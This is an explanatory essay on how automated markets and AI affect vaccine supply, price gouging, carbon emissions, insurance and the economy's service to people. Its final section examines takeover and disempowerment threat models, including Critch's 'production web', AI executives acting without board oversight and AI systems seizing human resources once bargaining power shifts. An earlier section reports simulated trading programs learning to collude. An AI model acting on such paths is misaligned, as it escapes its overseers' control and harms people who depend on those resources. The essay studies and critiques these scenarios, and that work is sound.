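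Testing a medicine and getting it approved may take longer than designing it. Moderna gave the first volunteer its COVID-19 vaccine 65 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Testing it and getting emergency approval took another 277 days. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 65 days, because the company still had to make the doses. AI could save more time by helping to choose trial sites or run factories, or by preparing designs before an outbreak begins.

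### Price caps and purchase promises

Most American states have laws against price gouging, meaning very large price increases in an emergency. Their effects in 2020 were mixed at best. Chakraborti and Roberts, in *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, found that such laws seemed to increase social contact, and may therefore have increased infections. If shops keep the price low and run out, people have to visit more shops. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for free markets, published this summary of their article. In another study, the same researchers found that online searches for sanitiser rose more in states with these laws, which would happen if people expected shortages. Searches are only indirect evidence of what people bought, and states with and without such laws may differ in other ways.

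Price caps also need enforcement. In Nepal, private laboratories charged more than the legal maximum for COVID-19 tests for weeks after the government lowered it, according to *The Role of the Private Sector in the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Online marketplaces can enforce limits more easily because they see every price. Cabral and Xu suggest forbidding new sellers to charge more than established ones. This would have stopped the steepest price increases for masks, but it provides no benchmark once established sellers have run out. It might also keep out a new seller with real stock and high costs.

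A simpler rule would temporarily limit how far repricing software may raise the prices of essential goods without a person's approval. Sellers could still charge more when their costs rise, but two programs could no longer double a price by responding to each other's increases. Governments could meanwhile pay factories extra for additional masks, so that factories would still have a reason to make more but households wouldn't have to pay the higher price.

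The main tool for vaccines is an advance purchase commitment, in which governments or donors promise to buy a product if it works. In the example of the $300 million vaccine, a promise that doubled the company's pandemic earnings to $4 billion would raise its expected gain to $400 million, making preparation profitable. But the company has to believe that the buyer will keep the promise when the vaccine is desperately needed and the price looks outrageous.

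Donors tested this with a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. From 2009, they committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of doses for poor countries. Michael Kremer and his co-authors later estimated that the vaccinations saved 700,000 lives, and that the vaccine spread through these countries faster than a comparable one without such a commitment. But companies had already developed the vaccine, so the case is better evidence about expanding production than about inventing something new. Doctors Without Borders argued that the donors had overpaid two large companies.

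In 2020, advance purchases helped companies build factories before they knew whether their vaccines would work, but also let rich countries reserve the first doses. Castillo and his co-authors recommended paying companies for production capacity, which gives them a reason to build more of it, whereas a contract for a fixed number of doses may only determine who gets them first. Governments could also set aside part of that capacity for poorer countries when they sign the contract, before their own voters are waiting for the same doses.

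## Do automated markets add to climate damage?

Fossil fuels are too cheap, because their price leaves out most of the damage from burning them. A program that uses these prices to find the cheapest fuel or the most profitable oil field will therefore pick options that pollute too much, as a person with the same figures would.

### What a barrel of oil really costs

Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator*. The agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) put the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne, or about $82 per barrel. If a refinery buys a barrel for $70 through an automated purchasing program, the full cost including climate damage is about $152, but the program's data include only the $70 price.

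Other estimates range from almost nothing to nearly twice as much, mainly because they use different discount rates. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future damage. At 2%, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as little more than $1. The table's official American figures come from Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) and the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. Its other figure comes from *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), which uses DICE, a common model of the economy and the climate.

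| Estimate | Damage per tonne | Damage per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | $1–7 | $0.40–3 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | $22 |
| DICE, for 2025 | $84 | $36 |
| EPA, discount rate of 2.5% | $120 | $52 |
| EPA, discount rate of 2% | $190 | $82 |
| EPA, discount rate of 1.5% | $340 | $147 |

The lowest figures counted only damage inside the United States. EPA (2024) acknowledges that its estimates still leave out many kinds of climate damage, so even the highest figures may be too low. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using such figures unless a law requires them.

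### AI in the oil fields

Oil companies search for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and studying the echoes. Processing such a survey used to take a year, and AI can cut this to about two weeks, according to a consultancy cited in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. InfoCom's *Η AI μπορεί να αυξήσει τις εκπομπές ενισχύοντας την παραγωγή ορυκτών καυσίμων* (2026) reports that the Norwegian company Equinor credited AI and new seismic technology with 27 discoveries. It also reports that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimates AI could add 5% to the oil and gas that companies are technically able to recover, and cut the cost of deepwater projects by 10%.

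A count of discoveries doesn't show how many of them the company would have made without AI. ExxonMobil gave a more usable figure in 2019, forecasting that a partnership with Microsoft could add up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, America's largest oil region. If the forecast came true and all the extra output was oil, burning it would each year emit 7.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and do $1.5 billion of damage, at $190 a tonne.

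Some of this oil would replace other oil. Extra production lowers the world price, so some competitors pump less and drivers burn more. The share of each new barrel that adds to world consumption is roughly

demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If both are 0.2, as in the oil example from Knittel and Pindyck, half of each extra barrel adds to world consumption. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus similarly estimated in 2014 that each extra barrel delivered by a planned Canadian pipeline would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. The increase ExxonMobil forecasts would then add 4–5 million tonnes of emissions a year, about 0.01% of the world's energy emissions.

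The effect is much larger if the whole industry becomes more productive. Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev estimated it in 2026 with a model of the world economy that accounts for new oil displacing other production. They used reports of AI's benefits to estimate productivity gains for fossil fuels and renewable energy, then compared 64 scenarios. Public Citizen, a campaign group, reports the result as an extra 0.47–1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2–4.8% of energy emissions in 2024. At $190 a tonne, that is $90–340 billion of damage a year. Emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no productivity gains to fossil fuels, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). If both industries adopted AI at the same rate, renewables' productivity gains would have to be at least four times as large as fossil fuels'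 to cancel out the effect.

The two Alpines left Microsoft over its work for oil companies and now campaign against such contracts, so they have a stake in the answer. Their numbers depend partly on oil companies' own claims about their success with AI, and *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* notes that the numbers are not a forecast for any particular year. The model leaves out methane, which would make the harm larger, and possible breakthroughs in clean technology, which would make it smaller. In a Wired article that Grist republished as *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*, Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved in the work, called it "a credible attempt" at a question nobody can yet answer for certain.

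Oil companies have used some form of AI for decades, and they drilled for profit long before that. The software makes more fields profitable to drill at the same oil price.

### Electricity for data centres

Data centres emit less than the Alpines' estimate for fossil fuels, though they get more attention than oil fields. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their share of world electricity demand would double from 1.5% to 3%. The IEA also expects their emissions to double, to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That is 2% of emissions from electricity and less than 1% of the world's current energy emissions. This figure covers every use of data centres, from films to chatbots, so programs that trade, lend or set prices account for only part of it.

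The figure could be too low if companies burn more gas than the IEA expects. Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions* (2026) describes two plants planned for data centres in western Texas that could together generate more than 10 gigawatts. If they ran all year and emitted 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would produce about 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a tenth of the IEA's global figure for 2035. But developers never build many of the plants they announce, and the IEA found that only about a fifth of such projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building.

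Some estimates are much higher. *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* estimates that AI could use up to 30% of the world's electricity by 2050 and cause more than 8 billion tonnes of emissions a year. This assumes that current trends continue for a quarter of a century, but shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections are already slowing construction.

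### When saving fuel leads to burning more

Software that saves fuel should reduce emissions, but it also makes things cheaper, so people buy more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a courier burns 100 litres of diesel to deliver 100 parcels, and route-planning software cuts this to 80. If fuel was half the courier's costs, the price of a delivery can fall by 10%. If customers then send 10% more parcels, the courier burns 88 litres, and 40% of the saving is lost. If they send 30% more, the courier burns 104 litres, which is more than before the software was introduced.

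Customers may also spend the money they save on something else that uses energy. Paul Brockway and his co-authors reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that, across an economy, rebound may cancel more than half the expected energy savings. AI shows a similar pattern. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, partly because people now ask for videos and long chains of actions. Sterman and Turliuk compare AI's emissions with its benefits in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In the climate simulator they use, even a fourfold cut in AI's energy use per task hardly reduces warming without new climate policy, according to MIT Sloan.

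If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, the rebound could be far larger, but estimates vary widely. *AI Adoption in the U.S. Adds ~900,000 Tonnes of CO₂ Annually* (Giles, 2025) describes research that puts the effect at 0.02% of American emissions. The IEA expects AI-driven growth to raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It expects most of this economic growth to come from office work and other services in rich countries, and these services need less energy than factories.

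Looking further ahead, Ye and colleagues estimate that AI would add 0.1°C to global warming by 2100 if it boosts growth about as much as earlier computers did, and 0.8°C if it starts a new industrial revolution. But they assume that governments do very little, with a worldwide carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year to only about $43 in 2100. Even in the milder case, they put AI's direct footprint in 2100 at 9.9 billion tonnes a year, almost thirty times what the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035. The 0.8°C estimate is therefore best read as a warning about fast growth with little climate policy.

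Advertising could also raise consumption, but the evidence is thin. An advert that persuades somebody to fly instead of staying at home adds a seat's worth of fuel, but one that only moves a traveller between airlines changes almost nothing for the climate. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested whether search adverts brought eBay extra sales by switching some of them off. They reported in 2015 that sales hardly changed, because most of the people who clicked would have come to the site anyway.

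Fast fashion is a more worrying case. The online clothes seller Shein uses software to see what shoppers like, orders small batches and reorders the ones that sell. This leaves fewer unsold clothes, but the company's reported emissions rose from about 9 million tonnes in 2022 to almost 17 million in 2023, as it sold more clothes and flew many of them to customers.

### Speculating in permits to pollute

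In the European Union, power stations and large factories have to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of permits, and companies trade them. Suppose it issues 1,000 permits this year and 1,000 next year, and a fund buys 100 now to sell next year. The price rises, and factories emit 100 tonnes less this year. Next year the fund sells, the price falls, and factories emit 100 tonnes more. The fund has changed who pays and when, but not total emissions.

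The one exception under Europe's actual rules is that speculators who hold permits for years can reduce emissions slightly, by adding to the surplus of unused permits. When companies and investors hold many unused permits, the EU puts part of its next supply into a reserve, and at the start of 2023 it cancelled about 2.5 billion permits held there. High-frequency traders can't reduce emissions this way because they hold almost nothing overnight.

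It is less clear whether speculation distorts the price. Permits rose from about €8 in early 2018 to more than €95 in February 2022, mostly after the EU had tightened its rules. ESMA reported in March 2022 that it had found no major faults in the market. But earlier that month, after Russia invaded Ukraine, permits had fallen by almost 40% in less than two weeks, although the EU had not issued more. Traders suspected that some investors were selling permits to cover losses elsewhere. In 2023 Simon Quemin and Michael Pahle warned that speculators could undermine carbon markets, and called for closer monitoring.

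Sudden swings in permit prices can do some lasting harm. A steelmaker considering replacing a coal furnace needs to know what permits will cost in ten years. If the price can fall by 40% in two weeks, the steelmaker may wait. The evidence doesn't show how much automated trading contributed to the swings.

### Programs that buy and sell electricity

Bidding programs in power markets can change emissions directly, because they help determine which power stations run. For example, a program charges a battery when electricity is cheap and sells the power when it is expensive, and about 15% of the energy is lost in charging and discharging.

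Suppose a battery takes in 100 megawatt-hours at night and delivers 85 in the evening, replacing gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. This avoids 34 tonnes of emissions. If the battery charges with wind power that would otherwise go to waste, total emissions fall by that amount. If charging it makes a coal plant run harder, at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the plant emits an extra 90 tonnes, so total emissions rise by 56. The trading program earns money in both cases as long as the night price is low enough.

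Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo calculated in 2015 that batteries run for profit would have increased carbon dioxide emissions throughout the American grid, by 104–407 kilograms for each megawatt-hour delivered. Many grids now have much more solar power at midday, so batteries are more likely to charge with clean electricity.

Software could also raise electricity prices through algorithmic collusion. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found in 2023 that simple learning programs running batteries in a simulated market soon behaved as if they were colluding. Such behavior mostly moves money from customers to battery owners. It could also raise emissions if the programs keep prices high by storing less solar power than competing owners would, because gas plants would then run longer in the evening.

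### Insurers that leave

Insurers use computer models of fires, floods and storms to decide where to sell policies. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and a model gives it a 1% chance of burning down each year. The insurer needs $4,000 a year just to cover the expected loss. If a better model puts the chance at 2%, the insurer needs $8,000. If the state caps the premium at $5,000, the insurer will stop covering the house.

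In 2024 State Farm, California's largest home insurer, announced that it would drop about 72,000 policies for houses and flats in the state, citing costs, the risk of catastrophes and the limits of regulation. The withdrawal changed who would pay for fire damage, without adding carbon dioxide to the air or making a fire more likely. When a home has no private insurance, the loss falls on the family, its mortgage lender or a last-resort insurer, whose costs other policyholders may have to share.

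Still, shifting a loss from insurers to households can make it larger. A family that can't rebuild may lose its savings and home for good, while an insurer could have spread the cost over millions of customers. But premiums that reflect the risk discourage people from building in places that are likely to burn. A few companies supply most of the catastrophe models, so an error in one could lead several insurers to stop covering the same town at once. California now lets insurers use such models to set prices if they agree to sell more policies in risky areas, so premiums can reflect the risk while some insurance stays available.

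### How much could AI save?

Researchers at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq made the most optimistic prominent estimate. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, at least 1.8 times the highest increase in the Alpines' study. The reductions would come from electricity, transport and food, for instance by getting more power out of wind farms and developing meat substitutes that people like.

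They depend on people using AI for these purposes. Scientific American reports that the researchers expect governments to play a vital part, and Nicholas Stern, the economist who chairs the LSE institute behind the study, warned against leaving markets alone to decide how AI is used. The estimate therefore describes what AI could do with help. The Alpines studied what happens when AI makes existing industries more productive in today's economy, which is closer to the case of profit-seeking software acting by itself.

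The IEA's more modest estimate is that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of what consumers and companies use, if shortages of skills, data and digital equipment don't hold them back. That saving could roughly cancel out the extra energy demand the IEA expects from AI-driven growth.

According to InfoCom, Lynn Kaack, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, pointed out that many earlier studies compared AI's savings with the electricity used by data centres and ignored the extra oil and gas. Ye and colleagues also calculated that AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output to offset all the emissions it causes in their model, by about 28% if its effect on growth is modest and by about 90% if it is revolutionary.

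### What carbon prices have achieved

A carbon price adds the missing cost to the data the software already uses. In the battery example, suppose coal power costs €30 a megawatt-hour at night and gas power costs €60 in the evening. The program pays €3,000 to charge the battery, sells the power for €5,100 and raises emissions by 56 tonnes. With a carbon price of €80 a tonne, coal power costs €102 and gas power €92. Charging would then cost €10,200 and bring in €7,820, so the same profit-maximizing program leaves the battery idle until there is spare wind.

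Carbon prices have reduced emissions in practice, though most were far below $190 a tonne. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and his co-authors combined studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions, typically by 5–21% compared with what would have happened otherwise. In France, manufacturers covered by the EU's permit system cut their emissions by 14–16%, and Jonathan Colmer and his co-authors found no sign that these manufacturers produced less as a result.

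Britain had one of the fastest results after it began in 2013 to charge power stations a tax on top of the EU permit price. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 9% in 2016. Marion Leroutier estimated that the tax reduced the power industry's emissions by 20–26% on average between 2013 and 2017. Britain already had gas plants that could replace coal, which helped. The tax made coal the more expensive option, so companies didn't need to care about the climate or change how they chose which plants to run.

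Oil is a harder case because AI lowers production costs while a carbon price lowers what producers receive. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and a field costs $62 a barrel to develop and run. A carbon price of $50 a tonne adds about $22 to the cost of burning a barrel. If producers absorb half of this, they receive $59, and the field closes. But if AI cuts the field's costs by 10%, to just under $56, it is profitable again. At $190 a tonne, producers would receive only about $29, and AI would have to cut costs by more than half to keep the field open. This fits the Alpines' finding that, while AI kept making fossil fuels more productive, a carbon price reduced the extra emissions but didn't remove them.

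Companies can also avoid a carbon price by moving production to a country without one. The EU has started to charge importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them, which makes moving less profitable.

A badly designed scheme can even reward pollution. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, some Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying waste gases that warm the planet thousands of times more than carbon dioxide does. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that the plants produced more of these gases than ever before once they could earn credits for destroying them. People found that loophole without AI, and software that searches for profitable loopholes could find others faster. A charge on every tonne emitted is harder to exploit than a payment for reductions, because nobody has to guess how much a factory would otherwise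 have polluted.

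## Could an economy run by AI stop meeting human needs?

The companies in the earlier sections all needed people as customers, workers or investors. The strongest claim about automated markets is that companies run by AI could stop needing them and then use up the land, water and energy that people depend on.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, set out the best-known version of this scenario in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He called it the "production web". It starts with ordinary office software and ends with human extinction:

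1. Companies buy AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. The assistants become good enough to manage employees directly, and companies that keep human managers fall behind.
2. Largely automated companies make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Mines, builders, utilities and robot factories can eventually supply everything the group needs, without buying from anyone outside it.
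3. Software and robots replace almost all the workers, who leave with generous payments. Goods become very cheap.
4. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Competition law doesn't help, because it looks for harm to consumers and prices are low.
5. People realise that the companies no longer serve them, but by then they can't live without them or shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen gradually run out.

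Critch explains the last step in the least detail. Oxygen is unlikely to run out, since burning fossil fuels uses only about 0.003% of the air's supply each year. Farmland and fresh water could run short much sooner, but a government can protect a river without competition law, because pollution limits and water rights apply however cheap a company's products are. The scenario could therefore happen only if these laws also failed, perhaps because officials were afraid to stop the companies that feed everyone.

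Critch wrote several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax theirs to keep up. In the fastest version, software agents win people over within a year by building up to 100,000 free houses a day.

All the versions end the same way because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues whichever people, companies or programs carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up. Shutting down one dangerous company would achieve little if a competitor took its place. Critch therefore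 wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer. But he wrote all the endings himself, so their similarity isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

### Would a company starve its own shareholders?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what the people they work for want), raised the main objection in the discussion that followed. He argued that competition may force companies to automate and to produce as cheaply as they can, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. An AI that serves the shareholders will pay them dividends or spend the money as they wish. If food becomes desperately scarce, it will work as hard to secure food as it once did to build factories. It would also warn the board if it foresaw a disaster. Christiano concluded that the scenario would happen only if AI systems didn't serve their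 owners, or if bargaining between companies broke down in a way Critch hadn't explained.

Critch agreed that bargaining breaks down, and described how. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its decisions. Then competitors drop their meetings and move faster. The board tells its own AI to stop consulting the directors, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop running their companies this way, but nobody arranges it, partly because competition law restricts agreements between competitors. The two grain-trading firms that dropped their order checks face the same trap.

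Critch also pointed out that small errors add up. A system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right has about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 in a row right. That matters if a single mistake is fatal, but companies can notice and correct most mistakes.

To Christiano, an AI that keeps the board satisfied while moving ever further from what the board wants is misaligned, and alignment research already aims to prevent this. So part of the dispute is about what "misaligned" means. The rest is about how much a company loses by looking after people, which Christiano thought was very little. Suppose investors reinvest 99% of their income on average, but one reinvests 95% and spends the rest. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested,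 the investor's share falls by only about 30%, and the investor still ends up almost 7,000 times as rich as before.

Critch expected ruthless companies to gain a larger advantage early on, and others to copy them. He also thought companies devoted to production would cooperate better than the societies they came from, because production is a simpler goal to agree on than human welfare. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business to them, so competition should eliminate this kind of cooperation.

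Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that governments would also have every reason to agree on limits if honest AI advisers told their leaders that automated companies were about to kill everyone. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than 40% of the world's output by his figures, and they had regulated companies and even invaded countries over much smaller dangers. Another participant replied that leaders might trust advisers that were honest but overconfident. The discussion didn't settle whether companies and governments would reach such agreements in time.

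Christiano's objection also applies to fewer people than it seems to. A company that faithfully serves its shareholders won't let them starve, but the families in most danger of hunger seldom own shares. The company could outbid those families for farmland or fuel while doing what its shareholders want. Human extinction would require AI systems that work against their owners, or a failure to coordinate, but people with no shares, land or paid work could face famine without either.

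### When companies no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments look after people partly because they need them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI can do most jobs more cheaply, companies will stop paying wages, and then stop making much of what workers used to buy. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, because each manager who replaces an employee is only trying to keep up with competitors.

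The paper distinguishes two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but influence less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Invented numbers show the difference:

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that people consume | 70% | 10% | 4% |
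| Amount that people consume | 70 | 100 | 40 |

Averages can also hide a shortage. AI might make entertainment and advice almost free while food and housing become more expensive, because both need land and software can't create more of it.

Companies don't always need human customers. A power company can buy robots from a factory that buys its electricity, and both can grow for years without selling anything to a household. National accounts would record much of this as investment. But investors normally expect to spend their profits one day. The economy could grow forever without supplying people only if its owners never wanted to spend, or if they couldn't control the AI systems, which brings back Christiano's objection.

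Who loses depends mostly on who owns what. Suppose a hectare of farmland rents for €300 a year and yields six tonnes of wheat, and a company offers €3,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. To keep growing wheat there, a farmer has to match the offer, which adds €450 to the cost of each tonne. If rents rise like this everywhere, a large family that eats a tonne of grain a year pays €450 more. A family that owns a hectare still comes out ahead because it collects €2,700 more in rent, but a family that lives on wages gets poorer and may lose those wages to AI as well. Data centres would have to use vastly more land than they do now to raise rents that much.

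Governments could spread ownership more widely. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were rich when the Industrial Revolution began, yet they lost power to entrepreneurs. But they didn't go hungry, so their history better illustrates relative than absolute disempowerment.

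### Can governments still tax and forbid?

A rich automated economy should be easy to tax. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special corporations for AI agents, relies partly on taxes to answer the fear that AI will disempower people. People would still be able to vote, regulate AI, and tax its profits to support those who had lost their jobs. Such taxes might even do less damage than taxes on wages. People may work less when their income is heavily taxed, but AI systems may have no desire for leisure.

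Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would influence governments as much as they do now. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives ordinary people some power over them. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and had automated its police would need people much less. Families that depended on its payments could not threaten to withhold taxes.

Countries that live on oil money are a partial test, and the results are mixed. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found large oil fields in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests voters should secure their claim on AI profits before those profits become enormous.

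*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can't protect people indefinitely from AI systems that place no value on human welfare. In simplified form, a bargain with such systems is secure only while

value of what people provide + cost of a conflict > value of the share people need.

Suppose people need resources worth 10. If their work is worth 6 to the AI systems and the systems would lose 7 in a conflict, they would lose 13 in total by taking the resources, so it isn't worthwhile. If those values fall to 1 and 4, the total loss is only 5, and taking the resources becomes worthwhile. Human control of chips and data centres would preserve some bargaining power. But this comparison matters only if the AI systems don't already do what people want, so the argument also depends on alignment.

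Governments may also find it hard to ban AI that they depend on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that markets and infrastructure could come to rely on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse. A country whose food deliveries all depended on one company's AI would hesitate to ban it, even with good reason. But people don't have to control every machine to protect what they need. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates control over AI systems from control over the things people care about. For example, a city could guarantee drinking water without understanding the software in its pumps, if it could detect a failure and had another way to supply the water.

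In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each change in the economy, culture or government makes the next loss of human influence more likely. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Jedlička expects people who feel threatened to organise, and their opponents to organise against them. The mere expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval, just as a false rumour can bring down a sound bank.

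This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but resistance can also fail. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered that people might notice and resist, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither paper measures which force would be stronger. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They cite Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. In the 2021 discussion, Critch had put the chance of extinction through a similar race at 10% or more this century. Both figures are personal judgements.

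### Is economic growth to blame?

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the pursuit of endless growth. They argue that AI developed in an economy that doesn't serve human wellbeing is unlikely to serve it either. Their alternative is "satisficing", or meeting several needs well enough instead of maximizing one number. They also propose limits on resource use, not-for-profit AI companies, and a preference for tools that people control over agents that act on their own.

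Resource limits would be a good answer to the last step of Critch's story, because they work whichever company is ahead. Suppose a district has 100 units of water and its people need 30. If the law reserves those 30, companies can compete freely for the other 70. Enforcing the limit doesn't require understanding the companies' software, but it does require measuring the water and being able to stop a company that takes too much.

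The diagnosis is less convincing than this remedy. Companies pursue their own profit, not GDP, and economies without private profit have also starved people. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials under pressure to meet grain targets reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959–61. This supports the warning against maximising a single number but also shows that abolishing private profit isn't enough. O'Neill and colleagues suggest models that could be used to test their proposals but don't run such a test, so their claim that AI would be much safer in a different economy remains a hypothesis.

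People may also need work for reasons other than income. O'Neill and his co-authors compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs rated easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, which account for language models, the pattern weakened or even reversed. The researchers therefore prefer a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. A job guarantee would also give people wages to buy food, but the money would still have to come from taxing the automated companies.

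### Several harms at once

A catastrophe might not require a self-sufficient machine economy. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single group rules the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. He argues that AI causes several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, that these harms make one another worse, and that together they could permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

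A simple example illustrates the second claim. Suppose a government can handle ten emergencies a year. Each emergency does 1 unit of damage if the government handles it and 5 if it doesn't. Cyberattacks, disinformation and unrest each cause four emergencies. If each problem occurs in a different year, the government handles every emergency and the total damage is 12. If all three occur in the same year, the government handles only ten of the twelve emergencies and the total damage is 20.

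Bales argues that a government can run out of capacity, inequality can cause unrest, disinformation can stop people from agreeing on a response, and rich people who can protect themselves may lose interest in solving the problem. Something similar already happens with hunger, even without AI. In 2026, war, El Niño and cuts in aid threatened some of the same countries at once.

The claim that many overlapping harms could lead to a permanent catastrophe is much more speculative. Bales describes three ways this could happen: extreme concentration of power, a loss of human control over society, or a takeover by AI systems. He focuses on what could go wrong, but acknowledges that some interactions between harms would help. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to stricter rules that prevent other harms. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve study. Even if he is wrong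 about the permanent catastrophe, overstretched governments could let many people die in a famine or an epidemic.

### Early signs

Each of these accounts predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Account | Early sign |
|---|---|
| Production web | Automated companies trade mostly with each other, and owners find it hard to change their decisions or withdraw money |
| Gradual disempowerment | Wages and household spending shrink as a share of output, and governments respond less to voters |
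| Growth-driven incentives | Not-for-profit AI developers take fewer risks than commercial ones facing the same competition |
| Interacting harms | Governments handle each emergency worse when AI is causing others at the same time |

The first sign would also help settle the argument between Critch and Christiano. If highly automated companies kept paying dividends and obeying shareholders' votes, even under strong competition, Christiano's objection would look stronger.

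*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but people benefit little. Child malnutrition, life expectancy and the amount of food a day's wage can buy would reveal this problem sooner than GDP would.

The labour share of income is hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable for more than a century, but a narrower official measure, covering American businesses outside farming, fell from over 60% around 2000 to about 54% in 2025. Most of that fall came before 2015, too early for language models to have caused it. Household spending has stayed close to 70% of American GDP.

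There is little sign yet of companies that can operate without people. Andon Labs' models started two businesses with real money, but they sold almost nothing, and Andon Labs' San Francisco shop relied on human employees. Very few British financial firms used agents with broad autonomy.

Trade between programs is already common on financial exchanges. If 55% of grain futures volume comes from automated orders, and orders are matched at random, about 30% of the volume has software on both sides. But people own these programs, set their limits and keep the profits. Outside finance, official statistics don't show how many sales AI agents negotiate with each other. Kulveit and his co-authors recommend measuring AI's share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions they make. Without such figures, a small production web could go unnoticed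 for a while, though a large one would be harder to miss because it would need land, electricity and building permits.
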